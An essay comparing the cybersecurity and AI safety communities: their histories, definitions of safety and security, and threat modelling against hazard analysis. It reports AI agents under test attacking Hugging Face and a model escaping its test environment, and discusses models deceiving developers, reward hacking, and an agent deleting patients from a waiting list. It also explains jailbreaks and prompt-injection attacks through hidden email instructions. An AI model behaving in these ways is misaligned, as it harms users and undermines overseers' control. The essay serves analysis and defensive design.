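# Cybersecurity Practitioners and AI Safety Researchers: Where Their Concepts and Cultures Conflict

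## The two communities and how each came to work on AI

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and their data from people who want to break in, steal or disrupt. AI safety is the study of how AI systems, especially very capable ones, could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Cybersecurity grew out of the hacker scene of the 1980s and 1990s and is now a large profession. AI safety began with philosophers writing about machines that did not yet exist and later became a branch of machine learning, the engineering of systems that learn from data.

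For years the two communities had little reason to meet, until AI models became good at hacking. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic delayed the release of its model Mythos because of the flaws it could find in widely used software. *AI security*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, opens with this episode. In July, agents being tested by Anthropic's rival OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and people from both fields tried to explain why.

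### Security: from bulletin boards to a profession

In the 1980s, hackers met on dial-in bulletin boards and traded ways to break into the computers then joining the internet. The administrators of those computers often read the same boards to learn how to keep hackers out. Goerzen and Coleman write in *Hacking Security* that a wave of arrests in the mid-1990s pushed some hackers to publish what they knew. When a hacker reported a flaw to the company that made the software, the company would often dismiss it as theoretical and tell its customers that hackers were the only danger. So some hackers hoped to force a repair by posting the details on the mailing list Bugtraq or in the magazine Phrack, where criminals could also read them.

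One hacker group, the L0pht, promised in its slogan to "make the theoretical practical". Another, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released a program that gave remote control of Windows machines, with or without their users' consent, and courted the press. Microsoft blamed the hackers at first, but by the early 2000s it was hiring them. The L0pht merged with a security firm in 2000, and its frontman, Peiter Zatko, later managed cybersecurity research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman's history based on dozens of interviews, describes how hackers also remade their image. They sorted themselves into white hats, who work within the law; black hats, who do not; and grey hats, who fall somewhere between. Because of the long quarrel with software makers, practitioners tend to believe in a flaw once somebody shows it working, and to doubt a maker's assurance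 that a product is secure.

Most cybersecurity work today is defence, although outsiders first picture breaking into systems. The United States had 192,900 information security analysts in 2025, with a median wage of $129,180, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*. Firms that design computer systems employ 22 percent of them, and finance and insurance another 17 percent. Analysts watch their employer's networks for breaches, investigate the ones they find, check systems for weaknesses, write reports, help colleagues with security products and plan for recovery after a disaster.

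The profession still gathers at hacker conferences, of which DEF CON is the best known. Black Hat came later and is more corporate. The veteran hacker Jason Haddix called it "a more 'Suit' kind of venue" in an interview for *Hacker AFK*, from HackerOne, a company that runs bug-hunting programmes. Academic security researchers have their own meetings, such as the USENIX Security Symposium.

### AI safety: from philosophy to machine learning

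AI safety has a shorter and more bookish history than cybersecurity. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces it to two writers, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than humans could turn out wonderfully or catastrophically, and that the difference is so great that work on steering it has to start before it is built. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic, holding that anyone who builds such a machine with current methods will be unable to control it and that humanity will die out.

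The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned these worries into tasks that a machine learning researcher could work on. It listed five:

- avoiding harmful side effects of pursuing a goal;
- preventing reward hacking, where a system scores well on its measure of success without doing the job;
- supervising a system whose work humans cannot check in full;
- letting a system explore without doing damage;
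- keeping its behaviour sound in situations unlike its training.

That agenda led to research on alignment (getting a model to pursue what people intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside it) and control (limiting the damage a misaligned model could do). Much of the money and motivation came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives high priority to humanity's survival. The field is no longer small. Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve AI conferences from 2020 to 2025 and classed 2,874 papers as purely about safety.

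AI safety researchers work in AI companies, in nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Palisade Research, in universities, and in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Newcomers often arrive through fellowships such as MATS. Much of the field's debate happens in public, on the Alignment Forum, Twitter and LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. 80,000 Hours compares the culture to that of open-source software and describes a closely connected field whose organisations write papers together and sometimes share offices.

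### Adversarial machine learning, the field between

A third group of researchers had been attacking learning systems before either community took much notice. Adversarial machine learning is the academic study of how someone can deliberately make a learning system fail. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field's first papers to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a filter and leave it readable. By 2006 others had sorted the attacks into two types: evasion, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained system, as the spammer does, and poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the examples from which the system learns. This was security research from the start, since the targets were spam filters, malware detectors and fingerprint readers, and it had its own workshops from 2007.

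Most AI researchers noticed only around 2014 that attackers could fool machine-learning models, after a team showed that changes too small to see could make an image-recognition network mistake one object for another. Biggio and Roli wrote partly to correct newcomers who thought research on these attacks began that year.

The image problem became the standard one because it has an exact definition. Given an image *x* with the correct label *y* and a classifier *f*, the attacker looks for a second image *x′* such that *f(x′) ≠ y*, while no pixel differs from the original by more than a fixed amount, commonly 8/255 of the full brightness range. Researchers then report how often the classifier is still right. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this a toy problem that remains largely unsolved. They argue that the problem is not even clearly defined for language models, because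 "harmful" text has no formal definition and the attacker may type anything.

The two communities trace the origins of this work differently. Roytburg and Miller describe AI security as a relative of AI safety that adapts safety's concerns to present-day systems. The dates don't fit that account well, because the spam-filter papers came twelve years before *Concrete Problems*. People who came from security are likely to see the current work on attacking language models as the latest stage of an old subject, while those who came from safety may see it as the near-term part of their own field.

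### Six basic terms

If a hospital's website checks that patients have logged in but not whose records they request, any patient can open any other patient's file. This flaw is a vulnerability, a weakness that lets someone break a rule the owner meant to enforce. An exploit is a working demonstration that the weakness can be used, such as a short program that fetches another patient's record. The exploit stops working once the hospital's engineers add the missing check.

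Suppose the hospital adds a chatbot. A jailbreak is an attack by the user, who writes an input that gets the model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a visitor might phrase a request so that the chatbot explains how to poison someone. A prompt injection is an attack on the user through instructions hidden in material the model reads. If a doctor asks the chatbot to summarise a letter in which the sender has hidden instructions, the chatbot might follow them and forward the doctor's messages to the sender.

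Harriet Farlow (2026), in *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, contrasts a code flaw, which a programmer can patch, with a model that hackers can prompt to leak data. In the second case, the developer may have to retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, or accept the risk.

The last two terms name ways harm can happen. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool. For example, a fraudster has the chatbot write fake bills in the hospital's style, and the chatbot does what its user wants. Misalignment is a model pursuing something other than what its developers or users intended. For example, the hospital tells an AI agent to shorten the waiting list, and the agent deletes patients from it. People trained to look for intruders can find this second case hard to place, partly because it involves no intruder or anyone who meant harm.

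### What keeps them apart

Both groups expect complicated systems to fail in ways their builders did not foresee, and both worry about people abusing AI and about losing control of it. Both also hold that an insecure AI system cannot be safe. Farlow makes this point from the security side and 80,000 Hours from the safety side.

Funding explains much of the distance between the two communities. A bank or hospital hires security staff to prevent ransomware, data leaks and fines, and judges them on that. It does not budget for the chance that a future AI system escapes human control. AI safety researchers are paid by AI companies, foundations and governments that want that risk studied. Employers do spend on AI skills. In *2026 Security Training Trends* (2026), a survey by ISC2, the main membership body for security professionals, 47 percent of security leaders named AI as the most pressing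 skill for their training to address. But employers will mostly want staff who can use AI tools and secure the ones they have bought.

Harriet Farlow was acting technical director of the AI hub at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, before she started Mileva Security Labs in 2023 to teach organisations about attacks on AI systems. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Harriet Farlow’s AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership*, she recalls asking customers to care about something they had never heard of when "the only evidence for this was classified".

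Harriet Farlow's account of the two communities is the fullest from someone involved in both, but it is one practitioner's testimony. The Future of Life Institute's *Harriet Farlow* profiles her as a researcher concerned with existential risk from AI. She also sells AI security training, so a gap in understanding creates demand for her business. LessWrong's automatic filter rejected her 2026 post under a rule against text written with the help of language models.

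The difference she describes is partly one of language. She writes that security people often hear AI safety as abstract and philosophical, "Terminator doom stuff", even when they share the underlying worry. They also get their news elsewhere, from security blogs, YouTube channels and local conferences such as BSides, where few speakers discuss human extinction.

Survey evidence only partly supports her, because the ignorance is not limited to security. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Machine learning practitioners also had little awareness of security threats, because making the product work came first, Boenisch and colleagues concluded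 from earlier interviews with 72 participants, cited in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026).

It is harder to measure how rarely security practitioners and AI safety researchers collaborate. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of co-authorships in their data were within AI safety or within AI ethics, the study of bias and unfairness in present systems. They did not count security as a separate group, so the figure is at best a hint of how closed AI safety might be to other fields.

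Security practitioners who have sat through years of vendor pitches also have some reason to hear a warning about superintelligence as another pitch. Vendors had been selling products labelled "AI" for a decade before ChatGPT, and many of these were disappointing, so buyers learned to discount the label. Buyers were also used to fear-based marketing, which Alspach (2026) writes in *Why The Cybersecurity Channel Is Essential As An AI Reality Check* the industry has never lacked and AI has sent "into overdrive".

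Practitioners remain wary after using current AI tools. In a 2026 survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the training company SANS, 78 percent were actively using AI in their security strategy, and 63 percent reported significant shortcomings in how it detected or responded to threats, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026). The Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports that the share citing such shortcomings had been 45 percent a year earlier, and that two-thirds of respondents said AI guidance had misled them at least once.

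Cybersecurity practitioners are not generally hostile to AI. In a survey of 16,029 practitioners by ISC2 (2025), 48 percent felt exhausted from trying to keep up with new threats and technologies, but 73 percent expected AI to create more specialised security skills, and many saw it as a chance to advance.

The AI safety community has been trying to recruit security practitioners for longer than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Farlow writes that in 2020 effective altruists did not count AI security among their causes. But Zabel and Muehlhauser, two staff members of the foundation Open Philanthropy, had already argued for security careers as a way to reduce global catastrophic risks (GCR) in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, published in June 2019. In 2022, Ladish and Heim urged the same community to prioritise information security in *Information security considerations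 for AI and the long term future*. These accounts are compatible because "AI security" has several meanings. The recruiters chiefly wanted people who could keep hackers out of important organisations, while Farlow specialises in the weaknesses of the models themselves.

The appeal has since become more urgent. The day after Anthropic announced Mythos, a LessWrong administrator posted *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*, a warning about the site's defences. 80,000 Hours now tells experienced security professionals to apply for jobs immediately, arguing that they can learn what they need to know about AI much faster than an AI specialist can learn security. It also says that many leaders in AI safety have little hands-on security experience, and that some do not realise when their ideas repeat existing security work.

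Moving from security into AI safety is still awkward. A security analyst usually meets AI through an employer's compliance programme, where promotion leads to more compliance work. The AI safety organisations that would hire the analyst are often small, with little supervision and few colleagues who know security. Not all of them need a security specialist first. *We need non-cybersecurity people too*, a security professional's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that good general engineers often do more for an organisation's security because they build systems that can be defended.

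The separation showed in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders invited three people to brief senators on the dangers of AI: the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident for the evaluation group METR. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Lee (2026) objected that none of the three had spent a career in cybersecurity, forensics or incident response. Lee argues that when a model breaks out of its test environment, people trained to examine evidence should establish what happened, as they would after any other break-in. One senator's guest list is weak evidence that security practitioners are generally excluded, and Lee grants that the AI companies do better, since Anthropic's team for testing its models includes people with experience of attacking systems. But Lee still finds a lack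 of investigators there, who would reconstruct an intrusion afterwards and contain it.

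## What "safety", "security" and "harm" mean to each side

Lee treats a model's escape from its test environment as a security incident, whereas many AI safety researchers would call it a safety failure. Writers disagree about how to separate safety from security. Some distinguish them by whether anyone meant harm, others by who decides what is acceptable, and others by what needs protecting.

### Accident or attack

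Engineers often distinguish safety from security by intent, using "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) apply this distinction to AI in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings. They define AI security as a system's resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

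They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation on the message he receives, and if his number differs from hers, he knows something went wrong. The checksum is useless against Eve, who rewrites the message on purpose, because she can calculate a new checksum for her version. To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she calculates from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

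Engineers can use the rule to work out which tools they need, but intent is hard to observe. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that ordinary users also provoke chatbots out of curiosity or for fun, and cite the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. If a bored teenager and a terrorist type the same jailbreak, the model fails in the same way and needs the same repair.

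Misuse is also hard to classify under the rule. When a fraudster asks the hospital's chatbot for fake bills and gets them, the fraudster intends harm but doesn't attack the system, so the case doesn't fit a definition of security that requires an attack. It doesn't fit a definition of safety limited to unintended outcomes either, unless "unintended" means unintended by the developer, and then safety would cover every successful attack as well. Lin and colleagues list deliberate misuse of chatbots under security, but note that the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 counts it under safety.

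### Society's tolerance or the owner's rules

The central question in *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) is who sets the standard for safety. Singhal uses the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard, which describes safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Society's current values determine how much risk is tolerable, and designers must allow for misuse they could reasonably foresee.

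Singhal's account of security comes from computer science. The owner of a system writes a policy that divides the system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones. A breach is any entry into an unauthorised state, whether or not it hurts anyone.

Singhal sees two further differences between safety and security. Safety depends on the whole system, including the people who use it, so nobody can establish it by checking one component, whereas owners often enforce security at the boundary of a single part. Safety work can also stop once society tolerates the remaining risk, at least until conditions change, but security work against an opponent who keeps adapting cannot. Singhal gives the example of a gun in a safe that only its owner can open. The lock keeps the gun secure but doesn't stop the owner from shooting someone, so society relies on laws, training and norms to prevent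 that.

Singhal uses this distinction to criticise frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out which model capabilities call for extra safeguards. Each company sets these thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. By Singhal's definitions this is security, because nobody has asked whether society accepts the remaining risk. Singhal grants that such safeguards can lower real risks and objects only to calling their success "safety".

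The argument depends on a very broad definition of a breach. If a developer forbids its chatbot to swear and it swears anyway, it has entered an unauthorised state, but few security practitioners would treat that as an incident. They usually look for someone who gained access or control that the owner did not grant. Singhal's definition of safety is also hard to apply to frontier AI, because society has not agreed how much risk from the technology is tolerable.

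### Protecting people or protecting the system

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by what is in danger. Safety means preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, and security means protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is a safety problem, while someone tampering with the car's training data is a security problem.

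One event can involve failures of both security and safety. When an attacker takes over a car and crashes it, the takeover is a security failure and the crash is a safety failure. Two people who argue over the right word for such an event may be describing different moments in it. A safety failure can also lead to a security failure. Lin and colleagues observe that a model trained to be too trusting is easier for an attacker to manipulate.

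This distinction is less clear when a system holds a person's secrets or acts in that person's name. If an AI agent manages someone's email, protecting the agent from outsiders is nearly the same job as protecting the user from the agent.

### Two kinds of harm

Security practitioners usually describe harm as the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. In a hospital, confidentiality is lost when an outsider reads a patient's file, integrity when someone changes it without permission, and availability when doctors cannot open it.

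Qi and colleagues apply these ideas to AI. A model's training data, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, and users' conversations with it may all be confidential. Attackers have recovered large chunks of training data word for word from commercial chatbots. Integrity covers how a system behaves as well as the data it holds. A jailbreak therefore counts as a loss of integrity, because it disables the model's guardrails (the training and filters meant to stop harmful answers).

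AI safety researchers generally use "harm" to mean a bad outcome in the world, such as a patient getting the wrong treatment, a terrorist building a weapon, or humanity losing control of its future.

A breach can happen without a bad outcome. Qi and colleagues describe a debate over whether jailbreaks mattered. Critics pointed out that a jailbroken model's advice on building a bomb was too naive to be useful in practice. From a security perspective, the attack had still defeated a guardrail that the developer relied on. Qi and colleagues argued that researchers should study such failures early, because the damage would grow as models became more powerful. The critics' objection has weakened since 2024, as models have become much more capable.

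A bad outcome can also happen without a breach. Lin and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that misreads an X-ray because of a blemish in the image. The patient may go untreated even though nobody has stolen, altered or blocked anything. A hospital's security team could find nothing wrong with this system. Similarly, a safety team that tests only for accidents could approve a system that a hacker can take over.

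### Four cases

The table applies the three definitions to four cases.

| Case | By intent | By who sets the standard | By what needs protecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a model to get weapons advice | Security | Security, since the answer breaks the developer's policy; also safety if the advice creates a risk society won't tolerate | Security for the guardrail, safety for potential victims |
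| A chatbot encourages self-harm with no attacker present | Safety | Safety; also security if the developer's policy forbids it | Safety |
| A hidden instruction makes an agent leak email | Security | Security; also safety if the leak creates a risk society won't tolerate | Security for the mailbox, safety for anyone the leak hurts |
| A model deceives its developer | Safety, unless the model counts as an attacker | Security | Safety |

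The definitions mostly agree on the first three cases. The self-harm case is the clearest example of a safety failure, and a security practitioner may have little to offer there because there is no intruder to shut out.

Writers disagree about whether a model's deception is a matter of safety or security. Lin and colleagues treat misaligned objectives as a safety matter because no malicious person is behind them. Singhal considers it a security breach when a model deceives its developer, because the model has entered an unauthorised state. Singhal reports that under California's 2025 law on frontier AI, such deception is a "critical safety incident" if it happens outside testing, subverts the developer's controls and materially raises catastrophic risk.

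Part of this disagreement is only about words, and people who design schemes for classifying incidents could settle it by picking a rule. The rest is about whether a model can intend anything. If it can, classifying an incident by intent could make the model an attacker and move the incident from safety to security.

### What goes wrong when people use one word for both

Qi and colleagues want anyone who manages AI risks, whatever definitions they use, to consider both accidents and attackers explicitly, because people who use one word for both tend to forget one of them. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration already required makers of medical devices to manage safety risks, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022.

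Early reports on language models had a similar gap. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's report on its Llama 2 model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, none of them in a discussion of AI security. They found the same split in research funding, where a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA funded that work separately. If academics who take "AI safety" to include security ask for an AI safety law, officials who understand the term more narrowly may write one that ignores attackers.

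People who think only about attackers may make the opposite mistake of dismissing a filter because a determined attacker can get round it, even though it prevents many accidental failures.

The distinction can also affect who pays for the damage. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company could be liable for harm caused by a model it released with no guardrails. If the company instead followed best practice and a user defeated the guardrails, a court might find that the company did not cause the harm.

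Translation adds to the confusion because Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*). In nuclear cooperation, the United States could share methods for preventing accidents more readily than methods for stopping attackers, since the latter might expose weaknesses in its own defences. Its negotiators therefore had to specify which they meant, and Qi and colleagues expect the same problem in talks on AI.

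### Four meanings of "AI security"

Even people who agree on what security is may mean different things by "AI security". The phrase has at least four meanings:

- **Protecting models from manipulation.** This is the concern of adversarial machine learning, and it covers prompt injection, jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- **Using AI for attack or defence.** Attackers and defenders could both use a model such as Anthropic's Mythos.
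- **Guarding AI companies against theft.** The main fear is that spies or criminals will copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model.
- **Keeping AI under human control.** Here the model itself may be the source of danger, and the work overlaps heavily with research on misalignment.

Writers often combine these meanings. The *International AI Safety Report*, in a passage that Lin and colleagues quote, defines security as resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks and leaks of a model's source code. This definition covers the first and third meanings.

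A company can succeed at one kind of AI security and fail at another. It could guard its model weights perfectly and still sell an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in an email. It could also build a model that no outsider can manipulate but that misleads its own developer.

### How "safety" widened

The meaning of "safety" has also been broadening. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) compares the word's use in AI with its use in safety science, the discipline behind safety standards for cars and industrial equipment. In safety science, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health traditionally meant death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma.

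The psychologist Nick Haslam calls it "concept creep" when words about harm gradually come to cover more kinds of things. In the 1970s, researchers used "bullying" for intentional, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The word later spread vertically, to milder acts such as single incidents, and horizontally, to new settings such as workplaces and the internet.

Fearnley and Habli find both kinds of creep in AI safety. The term has spread horizontally to systemic injustice, such as hiring software that disadvantages women, and to the risk of human extinction. It has spread vertically from trauma to low mood, loneliness and dependence on a chatbot. They think the technology explains much of this, because the systems that safety engineers used to assess did not talk with lonely people or shape what millions read about an election.

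A wider meaning of "safety" encourages companies to look for more kinds of damage and to state which ones they have dealt with. But it can give the field too much to cover. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination and keep laid-off workers in their jobs. A vague term also makes it easier for a company to present a general improvement in its model as progress on safety, which critics call safetywashing.

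Researchers' backgrounds affect which topics they see as scope creep in AI safety. Fearnley and Habli start from engineering, so the risk of extinction looks to them like a late addition. For researchers in the tradition of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, extinction was the original subject and bias was added later. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Yudkowsky guesses that researchers who study bias are deliberately broadening any term that people use for preventing extinction. In the same article, Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argues that making advanced AI safe includes reducing risks to human rights, social justice and democracy.

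Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the broadest meaning of "AI safety", which covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They reject reserving the term for catastrophes caused by future systems. Their definition would include work on bias, misinformation and privacy, as well as much of what security practitioners do to protect AI. Some security practitioners instead treat AI safety as part of AI security, including one cited by Qi and colleagues.

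### The institutes change their names

On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also gained a team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on studying criminal misuse of AI.

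This is security as police forces and intelligence agencies understand it. A criminal can use AI to make abuse images without breaching the confidentiality, integrity or availability of any system. Many of the institute's new priorities therefore fall outside computer security in the strict sense.

Defenders said that little had changed. Kyle promised that the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". Hogarth may be right about what most of the staff worked on, but the official remit shrank. Fearnley and Habli quote an earlier government document in which the institute listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety.

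Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the change. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) objected that the institute would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator. The group warned that AI systems might also malfunction while running power grids or financial markets, and compared the new focus to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot and ignoring the aeroplane. It cared less about the institute's name than about whether governments would keep testing for both misuse and technical faults. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected that the government was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence, despite the models' own cyber vulnerabilities.

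Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, saying that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, which partly answered the aeroplane objection. The AI Security Institute has also kept its wider interests. It still describes its goal as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial", and its recent work includes a study of how chatbots persuade people.

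On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. But he also wanted the centre to study "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The UK's institute has much the same priorities.

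In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a response from Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the change as the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since the centre would uphold national security standards while promising that they would not limit innovators.

By November 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that the federal government had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. The name has probably mattered less than the centre's other troubles, described in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated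 Press report carried by ABC News. The centre has no permanent head and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

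## Threat modelling and hazard analysis

Security practitioners and safety engineers both try to work out how a system could go wrong before anyone relies on it. In threat modelling, security practitioners start with an attacker and work out what that person could reach. Safety engineers use hazard analysis for aircraft, reactors and weapons. They start with a harmful state and look for what could cause it, with or without an attacker. AI safety researchers also use the term "threat model", but they usually mean something else by it.

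To compare the two methods, suppose a hospital gives an AI assistant access to its inbox for patient emails. The assistant reads each email, looks up the sender's record, answers routine questions, books appointments and forwards anything urgent to a nurse.

### Threat modelling

OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project*, from a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, reduces most techniques to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives a more detailed procedure, which begins with listing assets, the things of value that need protecting. The hospital's assets include patient records, the appointment calendar and the ability to send email in its name.

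Next the team diagrams how data moves through the system and marks the trust boundaries, which separate parts that deserve different levels of trust. An email crosses one boundary when it arrives from the internet, the assistant's request for a record crosses another, and its reply crosses a third on the way out. Data that crosses a boundary may be hostile, so engineers examine these points most closely.

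Then the team describes the attacker. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) does so under four headings:

- **Position:** an outsider who can only put content where the system will read it, a user with limited access, or someone who can tamper with a supplier's component.
- **Knowledge:** "black-box" if the attacker sees only what goes in and comes out, "white-box" if the attacker has full access to the model, and "grey-box" in between.
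- **Goal:** stealing data, changing the system's behaviour or stopping it from working.
- **Persistence:** a single attempt or a long campaign.

The hospital might plan for a persistent outsider with black-box knowledge who wants records. It should also write down which attackers it is leaving out, such as a spy inside the company that trained the model.

The team now looks for paths from that attacker to the assets. Many teams check each part of the diagram against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat.

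| Threat | Meaning | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger writes in a patient's name |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An email gets the assistant to cancel another patient's operation |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | A clerk changes a booking and blames the assistant |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data | The assistant sends one patient's results to someone else |
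| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Thousands of junk emails bury the real ones |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | Hidden instructions let an outsider use the assistant's access to records |

Microsoft warns that STRIDE doesn't replace thinking like an attacker. It also wants each threat to list the attacker, preconditions, action and consequences. In the hospital, one entry might describe an outsider who hides instructions in an email and receives another patient's test results, because the assistant can open every record and send mail without approval.

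Engineers plan the defences last. They add them in layers and assume that some will fail, because attackers chain several weaknesses together. The hospital could let the assistant open only the sender's own record, and have a nurse approve any reply with clinical details. Either measure would help if the other failed.

Outsiders can also use a finished threat model to see what the builders are promising. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that stated assumptions let people build imperfect systems with clear guarantees, and give later researchers something to refine. If the spy at the supplier steals the records, anyone can see from the threat model that the hospital never claimed to protect them against that spy.

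### Hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one of the most widely applicable methods of hazard analysis that safety engineers use. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets it out in four steps.

The first step in hazard analysis is to list the losses that stakeholders will not accept, and then the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that designers can control and that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. At a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard because engineers can control it, whereas the wind is outside their control. Flying is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight might crash, because nobody wants to prevent flight.

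The hospital might list a patient's death or injury as one loss and a leak of private information as another. One hazard is that an urgent email waits too long before a clinician sees it. Another is that a patient's details reach someone with no right to see them.

In the second step, the engineers diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The assistant sorts the inbox, a nurse supervises the assistant, and a manager decides how many nurses are on duty. In the third step, they ask how each controller's actions could produce a hazard. The assistant might fail to forward an urgent email, or forward so many harmless ones that the nurse stops reading them.

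The fourth step is to explain why that might happen. The cause may involve neither an attacker nor a broken part. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The computer mistook the vibration for a touchdown and disabled the thrusters in mid-air, so the lander crashed. The hospital's assistant could make a similar mistake. If a patient emails about chest pain, then about parking, and then writes "never mind, sorted", meaning the parking, the assistant might close the whole conversation.

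Engineers then estimate how severe and how likely each hazard is. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adapts a grid from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard. The grid rates severity from 1 (catastrophic, such as a death) to 4 (minor) and likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The missed chest-pain email might score 1C, meaning catastrophic and occasional. Engineers deal with the worst scores first and recalculate after each fix until the remaining risk is tolerable.

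Suppose the hospital gets two urgent emails a day and the assistant misses one in a hundred, or about seven a year. If a nurse skims the rest of the inbox and catches nine out of ten of those, the hospital still misses about two every three years. If the hospital will tolerate only one miss in ten years, the nurse has to catch almost 99 out of 100.

Somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable and take responsibility for that decision. *System Safety*, a US Defense Department guide, lists accepting the risk and documenting that decision as one of the eight elements of the military standard. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* states that developers of health software are legally required to do a risk assessment, and that the hospital adopting the software must do one too. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers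 West, 2025) contrasts AI, which still has no agreed threshold for tolerable risk, with nuclear systems, for which the first risk analyses set one during the Cold War.

### What each method misses

Both methods would identify the leak of test results. The threat modellers would start from the outsider's email and follow it to the records. The safety engineers would start from a patient's details reaching the wrong person and work back to several possible causes, including the outsider and a mix-up between two patients with the same name.

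The threat modellers would probably miss the chest-pain email, because it involves no attacker and none of the six STRIDE categories covers it.

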